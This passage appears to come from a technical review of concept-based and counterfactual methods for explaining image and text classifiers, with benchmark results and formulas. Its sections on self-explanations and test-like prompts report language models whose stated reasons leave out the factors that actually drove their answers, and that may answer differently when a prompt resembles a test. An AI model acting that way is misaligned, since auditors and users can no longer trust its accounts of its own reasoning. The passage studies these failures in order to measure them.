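2. Record the average change in the logit of the target class.
3. Keep the setting with the largest average increase.
4. Set aside the images for which this setting already had a large effect, and repeat with the rest.

Each classifier tested was at least 95% accurate. The table shows how often changing up to ten of the discovered settings flipped the predicted class, out of 1,000 images per classifier.

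| Classifier | Generator trained with the classifier | Ordinary generator |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 83% | 83% |
| Perceived age | 94% | 93% |
| Cat or dog | 25% | 16% |
| Species of wild cat | 67% | 19% |
| Healthy or sick leaf | 91% | 58% |
| Retinal disease | 100% | 0% |

The ordinary generator failed on retinas because it produced only healthy ones. A test that used it would have found no sensitivity to signs of disease, because the images never showed any. For cats and dogs, ten settings were too few, but forty flipped the model's classification of 94% of the images.

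People also checked the edits by watching animations of a setting being changed in one photograph, then picking which of two other animations showed the same setting being changed in another photograph. They were right between 92% and 98% of the time, depending on the classifier. Other people described the most prominent change in one to four words, and all of them used the word "glasses" for the age classifier's top setting.

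This shows that the edits look consistent and distinct, but participants named only the most prominent difference, so other changes could have gone unnoticed. An edit to the glasses might also slightly change skin texture, which could affect the age score. The risk may be greater here because the generator is trained to reproduce the classifier's output, and it could do this partly through details that people can't see.

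### Edits by diffusion models

*StylEx* needs a new generator for each classifier. Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, avoid this by using Stable Diffusion XL, a general image generator that follows text instructions. Diffusion models create images by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. A vision-language model first lists the properties that matter in a domain and arranges them in a hierarchy, for example "mouth features", then "beard", then "goatee". An editing tool adds each property to the same N photographs, and the method scores a property s by the average output of the classifier C for the edited versions:

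score(s) = (1/N) Σᵢ C( xᵢ edited to show s )

The photographs are the same for each property, so ranking by this score gives the same order as ranking by the average change. To save time, the search keeps only the highest-scoring groups at each level and looks at their subtypes. It can therefore miss a subtype that has a strong effect if its group scores low overall.

Kazimi and colleagues applied the method to classifiers of faces, leaves, retinas, birds, pets, clothing, food and places. Beards affected the age classifier's output, and the method could also compare the effects of different kinds of beard. For leaves and retinas, it found properties that *StylEx* had not, such as the colour of the leaf veins and a hole in the centre of the retina. Finding more properties does not necessarily make the list more accurate, though. Kazimi and colleagues also describe an influence measure that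 averages the absolute size of each change, which makes even an edit with no consistent effect look influential. If re-creating a photograph moves the logit up or down by 0.5 at random, the average change is about 0, but the average absolute change is 0.5. An analyst can estimate this background level by running the editing tool without asking for any change.

*Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) uses a diffusion model containing a layer with one entry per named concept. The model's built-in classifier works from these entries. A user switches a concept on or off while the model generates an image, and a mask confines the changes to the most relevant parts of the picture. The mask should limit side effects outside the masked area but not inside it, where, for example, a beard and a jaw occupy the same pixels. The edits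 also follow the correlations between features in the data, which makes them more realistic but means they may change more than the one concept the user chose.

### When the edit brings something else along

A generator trained on street photographs may draw bicycles along with cars, so Goyal and colleagues expect their method to reduce confounding but not remove it.

The error is easy to calculate if the effects simply add up. Take the classifier from the first section, which outputs 1 if there is a bicycle and 0 otherwise, and a generator that adds a bicycle to 30% of the pictures when told to add a car. Then

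measured effect = effect of the car + 0.3 × effect of a bicycle = 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3

This is better than the plain difference of 0.8 but still wrong, because the true effect is zero. The error can also hide a real effect. If cars lowered the score by 0.3, the measured effect would be zero.

Better image quality doesn't solve this, since a street scene can look realistic even with an extra bicycle in it. Some techniques for producing clearer edits make the problem worse. Diffusion models often use guidance, which exaggerates the requested attributes to make them show up clearly. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that the usual form strengthens all attributes equally, including those that an edit should leave alone. If the instructions include a gender label, a request for glasses could then also make a face look more masculine. The paper proposes sorting the attributes into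 groups, such as those the user changed and those that should stay the same, and controlling the guidance separately for each group. This needs no retraining, but it can protect only attributes that somebody has listed.

### Rendering the scene instead

A rendering program calculates a picture from a three-dimensional model of the objects, the camera and the light. It doesn't learn from photographs which things go together, so an analyst can turn a mug by 10 degrees without changing the rest of the scene. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) built such a system and used it to test a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier with 70% accuracy on ImageNet. They rendered objects from 16 ImageNet classes.

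When poses and sizes were random, average accuracy was five times as high against a factory yard as against a grey pier. The background affected accuracy more for oranges and lemons than for tennis balls. Leclerc and colleagues then rendered a coffee mug in 408 environments. Accuracy was highest in front of skies, fields and mountains and lowest in front of buildings and interiors, even though people usually use mugs indoors. The backgrounds with the highest accuracy were mostly plain, and accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background increased. A test that only compared "indoor" with "outdoor" would have made location look like the cause of an effect that probably comes from clutter.

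With rendering, researchers can also vary two factors together. The classifier usually recognized an orange at twice its normal size, but not in one sunlit mountain scene. Averaging over backgrounds would hide this failure, just as a partial dependence curve hides opposite slopes by averaging them.

To test the effect of texture, Leclerc and colleagues covered objects in animal skins, in 56 combinations such as a teapot with zebra stripes. On images that the classifier had labelled correctly with the original surface, accuracy fell by 90% to 95%, and the new predictions mostly matched the texture. This supports the finding of Geirhos and colleagues without the artefacts of style transfer. But it is still a conflict test, so it doesn't settle the dispute with Burgert and colleagues.

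The classifier's accuracy dropped when the inside of the mug was visible, and mugs in the training photographs usually contained coffee, so Leclerc and colleagues filled the mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee. With the viewpoint fixed, the prediction stayed the same for all the liquids in only 21% of cases. Coffee made "coffee mug" most likely, while more water shifted the predictions towards "bucket" and more milk towards "cup" or "pill bottle". The classifier recognized the rendered mug only 13% of the time even on a plain white background, so its predictions may have been unusually easy to change.

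To test whether such results hold outside the simulation, they modelled a real room and real objects. For each object, they chose five rendered scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong, then rebuilt them by hand and photographed them. The classifier was either right on both versions or wrong on both 85% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the simulation were uninformative. Agreement was lower for metal objects, such as hammers, than for objects made of simpler materials.

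Rendering solves the problem of learned associations, but only for things that somebody can model in three dimensions. Modeling a mug is feasible, but convincingly changing the age of a person's face is much harder. Rendered edits also don't always change only one concept. Each environment in these tests also lit the object, so changing the background changed the lighting too. An analyst could separate the two by changing the background while keeping the lighting fixed.

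### Stating which concepts cause which

Another option for faces is to keep the generator and specify what each edit should change. *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution* (2019) proposed an early version, in which the analyst draws a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each concept to those it influences. A generator then produces images in which the chosen concept and everything downstream of it have changed. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) does this with a diffusion model. It runs the model backwards to find the noise that would reproduce a photograph, sets the chosen attribute and updates those that depend on it, then generates a new image from the same noise.

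Goyal's effect keeps all other concepts fixed, so making a person older would leave their hair as it was. With a graph in which age influences hair colour, the hair may turn grey too, and the effect of the grey hair on the classifier counts as part of the effect of age. Bjøru and colleagues argue that this total effect is the more stable measure. If the list of concepts contains only "young", the whole effect of age is direct. If it also contains every visible sign of age, changing "young" while keeping those signs fixed changes nothing, so the direct effect is zero. The total effect is the same in both cases. An auditor may still want the direct effect, for instance to test whether a hiring model reacts to gender apart from clothing and hair.

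In their framework of December 2025, Bjøru and colleagues combine a causal graph with StarGAN and report the probability of sufficiency. For grey hair and a classifier of age, this is

P( prediction becomes "old" after do(grey hair) | no grey hair, prediction is "young" )

Unlike CaCE, it counts only changes that flip the prediction. The classifiers were two ResNets trained on CelebA, one for "young" and one for "attractive", each with an accuracy above 80%. Giving people grey hair changed the prediction from young to old in 32% of cases, while adding glasses did so in 0.2% and removing make-up in none. Grey hair had a much larger effect for men (58%) than for women (18%). The generated grey hair looked worse than the other edits, probably because few celebrities in the collection have it. Bjøru and colleagues note that this lower quality may have influenced some results.

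The second classifier had rated some young women without make-up as unattractive. Adding make-up changed that rating in 41% of cases if the graph let make-up alter the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows, and in 35% if it didn't. The data and graph don't determine the 41% figure exactly, and all the models compatible with both gave values between 40% and 44%. For rare combinations of concepts, though, the range can be as wide as 0 to 100%, so two analysts with the same data and graph could reach opposite conclusions.

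Bjøru and colleagues also computed TCAV scores for the "attractive" classifier. Arched eyebrows had the highest score, 0.995 for women and 0.977 for men, yet adding them by editing changed the rating for only 3% of women and 0.3% of men. Both results can hold, because a concept can raise the logit slightly for everyone and flip hardly any predictions. It is harder to explain why removing arched eyebrows changed the rating to "attractive" for 21% of the men who had them, since the TCAV score implies that removal should lower the logit for nearly all of them. Either the CAV includes something correlated with arched eyebrows, as Bjøru and colleagues suspect, or the edit changed more than the eyebrows.

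The second possibility is real, because the graph covers only the concepts and not the generator's pixels. StarGAN treats "young" as a yes-or-no property, so when it redraws a person who is nearly old but labelled young, it can make them look younger even when it was meant to change something else. Bjøru and colleagues checked the images only by looking at them. Listing more concepts helps, because training then penalizes the generator for confusing them. For example, if "young" is the only concept listed, the generator may add grey hair whenever it makes someone older, and listing grey hair as well discourages this.

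This protection does not extend to concepts missing from the list. Here, the classifier, the generator and part of the causal graph all came from the same photographs. If two unrelated properties occur together in those photographs and only one is on the list, the generator may learn to change both when it is set to change the listed one. The test would then attribute the classifier's response to the wrong property, and the graph would not show the error.

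## Changing one concept in a text

People can edit a restaurant review by hand, whereas editing a photograph convincingly takes an image generator or a rendering program. If a review praises the lobster and the decor but complains about a rude waiter, an editor can make the waiter friendly and leave the rest unchanged. An analyst then uses a model to predict the star rating of each version. The difference between the two predictions is the effect of service on the model's prediction for that review, and the average over many reviews is the causal concept effect from the previous section.

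The analyst can pay a person to write the second version, ask a language model to write it, or search a collection for a real review that describes good service and otherwise resembles the original. The last option, called matching, is cheap and uses only authentic text, but the matched review describes a different meal at a different restaurant.

### Reviews that people rewrote

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) is a benchmark built from human rewrites. It starts with 2,299 reviews from the booking website OpenTable and covers four concepts: food, service, ambiance and noise. A review can be positive or negative about each concept, or not mention it ("unknown"). Crowdworkers received a review and a goal, such as making it negative about the food, and wrote what the customer would have written if the food alone had been different. The originals and rewrites total 15,089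 texts.

For each text, five people labelled the four concepts and five gave an overall rating from 1 to 5 stars. The majority label matched the editing goal for 99% of the edits. The labels don't show whether the tone or length also changed, and many edits were far from minimal. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1, the amount of editing clustered around 0.28 and 0.77.

Because people rated both versions, the benchmark contains each concept's effect on human ratings as well as on a model's predictions. The table shows the average change in stars when a concept goes from negative to positive. The model is BERT, trained to predict the rating.

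| Concept | Human rating | BERT's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, and the order is the same in both. But service affects BERT's predictions about 45% more strongly than it affects human ratings, so an analyst can't infer the effect on the model from the effect on people.

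### A simple match beats most methods

The main purpose of the benchmark is to test explanation methods. For one review, the measured effect is

individual effect = f(edited review) − f(original review)

where f gives a probability for each star rating, so the effect is a list of five changes. An explanation method must predict this list without seeing the edited review. Abraham and colleagues measure its error in three ways. Cosine distance compares only the direction of the two lists, the norm difference compares only their overall size, and Euclidean distance reflects both.

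The baseline was a simple form of matching. It predicts the original review's concept labels, picks a random real review with the labels that the edited version should have, and takes the difference in the model's output between the two reviews. This baseline was the best method for both direction and size, and only two of the other six methods equalled it on any measure. One removes the concept's linear traces from the activations, and the other trains a simple model to imitate the classifier from concept labels alone.

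TCAV was among the methods that did worse, though the comparison put it at a disadvantage. The researchers used the conceptual sensitivity for each star rating instead of the TCAV score, and this sensitivity is a slope, which need not match the size of a large change. The baseline also took into account whether the edit was meant to make the food positive or unknown, while TCAV gave the same output in both cases. The result shows that the slope along a CAV poorly predicts the effect of an actual rewrite, but it does not show that the CAV points the wrong way.

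### Asking a language model for the rewrite

*Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals* (Gat, Calderon and colleagues, 2023) compares matching with rewriting by a language model. Both require a causal graph, because the analyst has to decide what else may change when the concept changes. In the paper's example of a patient's message to a doctor, one disease causes both a cough and a loss of taste, and a bad cough can cause a sore throat. A rewrite that removes the cough should keep the loss of taste, which is a confounder. The sore throat is a mediator, because part of the cough's effect passes through it. It should stay if the analyst is measuring the direct effect, but may disappear if the analyst is measuring the total effect. The prompt therefore names the concept to change and the concepts to hold fixed.

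The matching method used an encoder trained to turn each text into a list of numbers, and picked the candidate whose list was most similar to the original text's. Training made each review's list more similar to those of ChatGPT's rewrites of it and of valid matches, and less similar to those of versions in which the wrong concept had changed. This search can be 1,000 times faster than generating a rewrite.

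They tested the methods on CEBaB with five models and 24 kinds of concept change. The table gives the average of the three error measures for estimates that use one substitute text and for estimates that average over ten.

| Source of the substitute text | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Small language model trained on human rewrites | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three example rewrites | 0.30 | 0.28 |
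| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the specially trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching with an encoder trained to predict the rating | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting was clearly better than matching. Using ten texts helped every method, probably because the substitutes' differences in length and style partly cancel. The specially trained encoder's error was lowest at about 20 matches and then rose as worse candidates entered the average. When Gat and colleagues added the human rewrites to the collection, the encoder's error with one match fell to 0.09, so its main problem was that the collection rarely contained a good match.

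### Getting the order right

Someone checking a hiring model may only need to know whether gender matters more than experience, and not by how much. Gat and colleagues call an explanation method order-faithful if, for any two concept changes,

score(change 1) > score(change 2) exactly when effect(change 1) > effect(change 2)

Here the score is the method's expected output and the effect is the true causal concept effect. The scores can be on any scale.

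They prove that a method which uses only the observed data can't always be order-faithful. The proof adds a hidden confounder that reverses the true order of two effects without changing the observed texts. The method gives the same ranking before and after the reversal, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases. They also prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful if the substitute texts get, on average, the same predictions as the true counterfactuals would. A language model doesn't meet this condition if it makes every reviewer sound more cheerful when it rewrites a review to describe better service, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that rewrites are order-faithful in practice.

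### Texts with a known recipe

A human rewrite shows what a crowdworker thinks would have been different, which may not be what would really have been different. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this by specifying the whole process that produces the texts. They draw a causal graph, write an equation for each concept and have GPT-4o turn the resulting values into a text. In their interviews with nurses, the equation for the nurse's department is

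department = round(0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise), kept between 0 and 3

Gender is 0 for female and 1 for male, and race is a code from 0 to 3. The departments are family practice (0), intensive care (1), psychiatry (2) and emergency (3).

GPT-4o also receives a persona, which is a few facts about the person, and a template for the structure. Without these, the texts would all sound alike, because the researchers turn off the randomness in its choice of words. To create a counterfactual, they follow three steps:

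1. Keep the noise values, persona and template of the original text.
2. Set the chosen concept to its new value.
3. Recalculate every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

In one published example, a male nurse whose race has the code 0 works in psychiatry. If the noise was 0.7, the equation gives 0.5 + 0 + 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.6, which rounds to 2. For a woman, it gives 1.1, which rounds to 1. This matches the counterfactual interview, in which the nurse works in intensive care.

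The label, the nurse's experience of violence, has its own equation:

violence = round(0.5 × (gender + department) − 0.2 × (age + race + licence + tenure + seniority) + 0.8 + noise), kept between 0 and 2

For this nurse, the five codes in the second bracket add up to 3. With an average noise value of 0.3, the result is 2 (physical violence) for the man and 1 (verbal violence) for the woman, if the other codes stay the same. Half of the drop comes directly from gender and half from the change of department. A human editor who only swapped the pronouns would miss the half that comes from the department.

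There are three datasets:

| Dataset | Texts | What the model predicts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | Interviews with nurses | No, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | Posts in a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 |
| CV screening | Applicants' personal statements | One of three quality levels | 998 |

The texts average 310 to 350 words, much longer than the restaurant reviews. In the disease data, the arrows run from the label to the concepts, because the disease determines the symptoms. In the CV data, gender affects quality only through other concepts, such as education and work experience.

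Thirteen people checked a sample and found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the CVs, perhaps because GPT-4o tends to leave out socially sensitive details. They rated the counterfactuals 4.4 out of 5 for plausibility.

### Matching overtakes rewriting

Toker and colleagues trained three small models on each dataset and also tested two larger ones, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o, using only a prompt. They scored the explanation methods by error distance, which is the average of the three CEBaB measures, and by order-faithfulness. The order-faithfulness score is how often a method correctly identifies which of two concept changes to the same text has the larger effect on each class. If improving an applicant's education raises the probability of "outstanding" by 0.30 and changing their age raises it by 0.05, a method that gives these changes scores of 12 and 3 has the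 right order, even though the scores are useless as estimates of the effects.

The last column of the table applies the same idea to whole datasets and ranks the concepts by overall importance. It averages the results that Toker and colleagues report for each dataset.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness, single texts | Order-faithfulness, whole datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
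| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Matching on predicted concept labels | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Matching, general sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Matching, encoder without task training | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Rewriting by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Erasing the concept from activations (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| ConceptSHAP with TCAV vectors | – | – | 0.41 |

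ConceptSHAP divides the credit for a model's performance among the concepts, and here it uses the directions that TCAV finds. The researchers could run it and the erasure method only on the three small models. Even the best method got the order wrong in about a quarter of the comparisons within single texts.

Rewriting won easily on CEBaB but lost on this benchmark. Toker and colleagues argue that people and language models both edit by changing as little as possible, so a benchmark made of human edits rewards imitation of human editors. Their own benchmark has a similar bias towards matching. The matching methods chose from texts that GPT-4o had written by the same procedure as the correct answers, while Gemini wasn't given that procedure. On each benchmark, the winning approach's texts came from the source most similar to that of the reference texts, so neither result shows which approach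 would do better on real CVs.

The prompt may also have slightly worsened Gemini's results. Toker and colleagues used one that named the confounders and mediators, and describe it as the best of four. But in their comparison, a prompt that listed all the concepts without their roles had a lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and a higher order-faithfulness (0.58 against 0.54). These differences are too small to change the overall result.

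The success of the encoder trained to predict the label is harder to explain. On CEBaB, the same approach was no better than picking a random review with the right concept value. Such an encoder places texts with similar predictions close together, so one would expect it to choose matches that make every effect look small. The two studies used different encoders and different texts, and an analyst can't assume that either table's ranking will hold on a new dataset.

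### Low sensitivity to gender and age

The same pairs also show how strongly each model responds to a concept. For each pair, Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the three class probabilities, then average over all pairs. The maximum is 2, when the model moves all its probability from one class to another. The true effect is the same quantity calculated for the label from the equations. Qwen-2.5 is one of the small models trained on the data.

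| Concept | Qwen-2.5 | Llama-3.1 | GPT-4o | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence: race | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Violence: gender | 1.31 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 1.27 |
| Violence: age | 1.05 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1.15 |
| Violence: department | 1.31 | 0.23 | 1.20 | 1.23 |
| CV: race | 0.52 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.64 |
| CV: gender | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| CV: age | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| CV: education | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.68 | 1.36 |

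Toker and colleagues conclude that models used with only a prompt are less sensitive to demographic concepts, probably because of deliberate choices in post-training, when developers adjust a model's behaviour. The evidence is mixed. In the violence data, Llama-3.1 responded equally weakly to every concept, so its low values for gender and age are not evidence of a specific insensitivity to demographics. GPT-4o fits the conclusion for gender and age, since it responded strongly to the department, but its response to race in the violence data was above the true effect. It was the only proprietary model in the study, and nobody tested it before post-training, so the explanation is still a guess.

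Even if all the scores were low, they would be hard to interpret as measures of fairness. GPT-4o's score of 0.21 for gender in the CVs could mean that about one candidate in ten moved to a different quality level, or that every candidate's probabilities shifted by about ten percentage points. Because the formula uses absolute changes, it doesn't show whether men or women benefited. It also measures the total effect of gender, including indirect effects. In this dataset, changing an applicant's gender can change their education, so a model that used only education would still score above zero for gender.

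Other features of the test could make the response smaller than it would be in use. About 15% of the intended concept values were missing from the CVs, so the model couldn't respond to them. The synthetic statements are supposed to state or clearly imply the applicant's gender and race, whereas a real CV may only hint at them through a first name, a sports club or a gap in employment. Post-training could teach a model to disregard explicit statements without affecting its response to such hints. The prompt for the CVs could instead have made the response larger, because it told GPT-4o to use both professional and demographic information, which an employer is unlikely to do. An auditor would need to repeat the test with the employer's prompt and realistic CVs.

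### Stated reasons and measured effects

A concept test can also check a language model's written explanation of its answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5 chose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. Across 100 trials, it preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations mentioned age, skills and character, but never gender.

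To do this systematically, GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The tested model answers each version 50 times. The measured effect of a concept is

effect = average over the edits of D( answers after the edit, answers before )

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two distributions of answers are identical and grows as they differ. The stated effect is the share of explanations that present the concept as a reason. Matton and colleagues define faithfulness as the correlation between measured and stated effects across the concepts in a question, averaged over the dataset. A statistical model pools information across questions, because 50 answers alone give noisy estimates.

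They used 30 questions about social stereotypes and 30 from medical licensing exams. The brackets contain 90% credible intervals.

| Model | Stereotype questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 [0.42, 1.00] | 0.50 [0.18, 0.77] |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 [0.24, 0.86] | 0.34 [0.05, 0.65] |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 [0.28, 0.91] | 0.30 [0.01, 0.59] |

The oldest model has the highest values, but the intervals overlap so much that other questions could easily produce a different order. The individual cases are more informative. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. GPT-4o almost always answered that this couldn't be determined, explaining that what the men were doing was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, it often chose the man who had asked for help, although his behaviour was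 just as ambiguous. The measured effect was 0.64 for wealth and 0.03 for the men's tasks, yet the explanations always mentioned the tasks and never the wealth.

Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model decline to judge people when a question mentions their social identity. This caution may be desirable, but the model's stated reason was still incomplete. In one medical question, Claude's explanations never mentioned the patient's mental state on arrival, which had the largest measured effect (0.32), but almost always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07.

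A single correlation can hide this kind of omission. For the bake sale question, GPT-3.5 had a correlation of 0.72 although its explanations almost never mentioned wealth, which had a measured effect of 0.28. They did mention the tasks, which had a larger effect, and with only three concepts that was enough for a high correlation. The method can also fail when concepts are correlated. If a reader can infer a patient's condition from her vital signs, deleting the condition may change nothing, just as deleting one copy of a duplicated column may not change a model's output.

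Later studies define faithfulness differently. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) inserts one detail into a question, such as the word "secretly" in a sentence about someone who stayed late to finish a colleague's report. The explanation counts as faithful if it mentions the detail when the decision changed and leaves it out when the decision stayed the same. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) has a second model predict the first one's answers to related questions, with and without its explanation:

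gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

An explanation can omit a major cause and still pass this test if it helps with the related questions the researchers happened to choose.

*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has a model explain its answer by editing the input so that the answer should change, then tests whether it does. The share of successful edits rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. This doesn't contradict the high values for GPT-3.5, because the tasks are different. A model may be able to find an edit that changes its answer and still omit the decisive concept when asked for its reasons.

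### Prompts that look like tests

A model might also answer the stereotype questions cautiously because they come from a benchmark for social bias and resemble a test. An analyst can treat this resemblance as a concept and vary it separately from wealth. One version presents the two men in a multiple-choice question, and the other presents the same facts in an email from the organizer of the bake sale. Each version also needs a copy without the information about wealth. If removing that information changes the answers only in the multiple-choice format, the caution depends on the format.

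With access to the model's internals, the analyst could instead train a relative CAV on test-like and ordinary prompts and shift the activations along it. Shifts of the same size in random directions would show how much any disturbance changes the behaviour. It is hard to isolate the concept with either approach because an email, for example, is usually longer and less formal than an exam question and implies a user with a practical need. A CAV trained on such examples could represent any of these differences.

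### What a rewrite brings along

The same problem affects more common concepts. Gat and colleagues built a second benchmark from tweets about subjects such as feminism and climate change, and had GPT-4 rewrite them as if people of a different age, gender or job had written them. GPT-4 rewrote one tweet about street harassment as a teenage girl's, with "OMG" and a mention of a stepmother. When it then changed the girl's job to farmer, it also replaced "OMG" with "Gosh", turned the stepmother into "ma" and moved the harassment to the fields. A model's response to this edit therefore includes its response to a rural stereotype, a new setting and a different tone. Rewriting beat matching on this benchmark too, but GPT-4 had also written the reference texts, so the test couldn't penalize stereotypes that the language models share.

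Length is a similar problem, because removing a complaint about the waiter shortens a review, and a model may respond differently to short reviews. A rewrite that changes the wording but none of the concepts shows how much rewriting alone affects the model's output, just as running an image editor without requesting a change does for images. Using different people or language models for the rewriting also helps, since they are less likely to share habits.

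Some concepts can't change without changing others. A rewrite that makes an experienced applicant 22 years old must either shorten the applicant's career or describe an impossible person, like those in the insurance table. The causal graph determines which happens, and reasonable people may draw that graph differently.

Text tests need no gradients or activations, so unlike CAVs they work on models available only through an interface. But many interfaces return answers without probabilities, so the analyst has to ask the same question repeatedly and count the answers. If a model picks each of two candidates about half of the time, 50 answers estimate each candidate's share with a standard error of 7 percentage points. The analyst would need about 5,000 answers to each version of a single question for a shift of 2 points to be twice its standard error.

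## Checking the tests on models whose cues are known

When a concept test suggests that a skin-cancer classifier relies on rulers, researchers can't look up whether it does, because training leaves no record of the cues a model has learned. So they check the test on a model with a planted cue. They add a mark to the training pictures of one class, train a model and confirm by direct experiment that it relies on the mark. Then they see whether the concept test also detects this reliance. Kim and colleagues did this on a small scale with their captioned photographs.

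These checks can expose two kinds of error. A false alarm occurs when the test flags a concept that the model doesn't use. A miss occurs when the results don't reveal a cue that the model relies on, often because nobody chose to test for it. Testing more concepts makes misses less likely but creates more opportunities for false alarms.

### Planting a cue and measuring it

A model doesn't always learn to use a planted cue, so researchers have to measure how much the trained model relies on it. For example, some of the networks that Goyal and colleagues trained on coloured bars didn't use the colour.

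Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, planted shortcuts, which are cues that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. One was a hospital's tag on X-rays of children's hands. They took pictures without the mark that the model did not assign to the marked class j, added the mark, and counted how often the prediction changed to j:

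spurious score = P( prediction is j after adding the mark | prediction was not j before )

They called a model spurious if the score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every class and every mark they tested.

Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022), in *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, used a program that draws two invented animals, Peeky and Stretchy, out of eight blocks each. The position of the legs determines which animal it is. Some positions are ambiguous, and for those the researchers made Stretchies more likely to be red and Peekies more likely to be blue. They also linked the shape of the blocks to the leg position, but left the background and the animal's posture unrelated to the class. Because the program can redraw a picture with only one attribute changed, they could measure each attribute's effect on the trained network.

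| Attribute changed | Predictions that flipped | Median change in logit | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

Here, R² measures how well a straight line fits the relationship between the change in the attribute and the change in the logit. Bending the body moved the logit slightly more than changing the block shape did, but not in a consistent direction. So even with a perfect editing program, the "true" ranking of shape and bending depends on whether the researcher counts all changes in the logit or only consistent ones.

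### Dogs in the bamboo forest

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects such as dogs and backpacks into photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They used ten kinds of object and ten kinds of scene, and made 1,000 pictures of each combination, for a total of 100,000. Every picture has two correct labels, so they trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene.

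Removing the objects reduced the object classifier to guessing and did not lower the scene classifier's accuracy at all. A dog therefore matters more to the object classifier, although nobody knows exactly how much it matters to either. The main measure uses only this comparison:

model contrast score = importance of the object in the object classifier − its importance in the scene classifier

The importance is the TCAV score for TCAV and the average value inside the object's outline for a heatmap. TCAV had the highest contrast, closely followed by Grad-CAM, a heatmap method that uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer.

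In a second experiment, Yang and Kim trained ten scene classifiers on images with dogs in a growing number of classes, from only bamboo forests for the first classifier to every class for the tenth. A dog therefore identified the class for the first classifier but was useless as a cue for the tenth. They measured how much each classifier's accuracy on bamboo forests fell when they removed the dog. TCAV's contrast scores followed these drops more closely than those of any heatmap method. However, the drops were between 14 and 21 percentage points when up to six classes had dogs, and close to zero when seven or more did. The close match is therefore mostly evidence that TCAV can distinguish a dog that affects accuracy from one that doesn't, and weaker evidence that it can detect finer differences.

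The benchmark has two more measures, which apply only to methods that explain individual pictures. The input dependence rate is the share of pictures in which an irrelevant pasted object gets less importance than the background it covers. The input independence rate is the share in which adding a patch that doesn't affect the model's output changes the importance of that region by less than 10%. The plain gradient did well on both but had a low model contrast score, so the best method depends on the measure.

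The test was fairly easy for TCAV. Each object appears equally often in every scene, so a CAV for dogs is unlikely to pick up bamboo as well. Kim, TCAV's lead author, was also testing her own method. In a real audit, the analyst usually has one model instead of a pair, and pictures in which many things occur together.

### Dividing up a layer's variance

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that correlated concepts cause false alarms because linear probes and CAVs treat each concept separately. Their method, ICON (short for "independent canonical concepts"), considers all of the concepts at once. It divides the variance of a layer's activations, meaning how much they vary between inputs, into shares that add up to 1:

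Σₖ share of concept k + share of the outcome + unexplained share = 1

The outcome is the label that the model should predict, such as "melanoma". It stands in for whatever legitimate evidence the model has learned. The analyst needs a set of audit pictures with labels for the outcome and for every concept, then follows these steps for each layer:

1. Put all activations and concepts on a common scale.
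2. Find the weighted combination of activations and the weighted combination of concepts that have the largest covariance with each other. The technique is called partial least squares.
3. Subtract what this pair accounts for and look for the next pair, stopping when a new pair adds less than 1% to the squared covariance explained.
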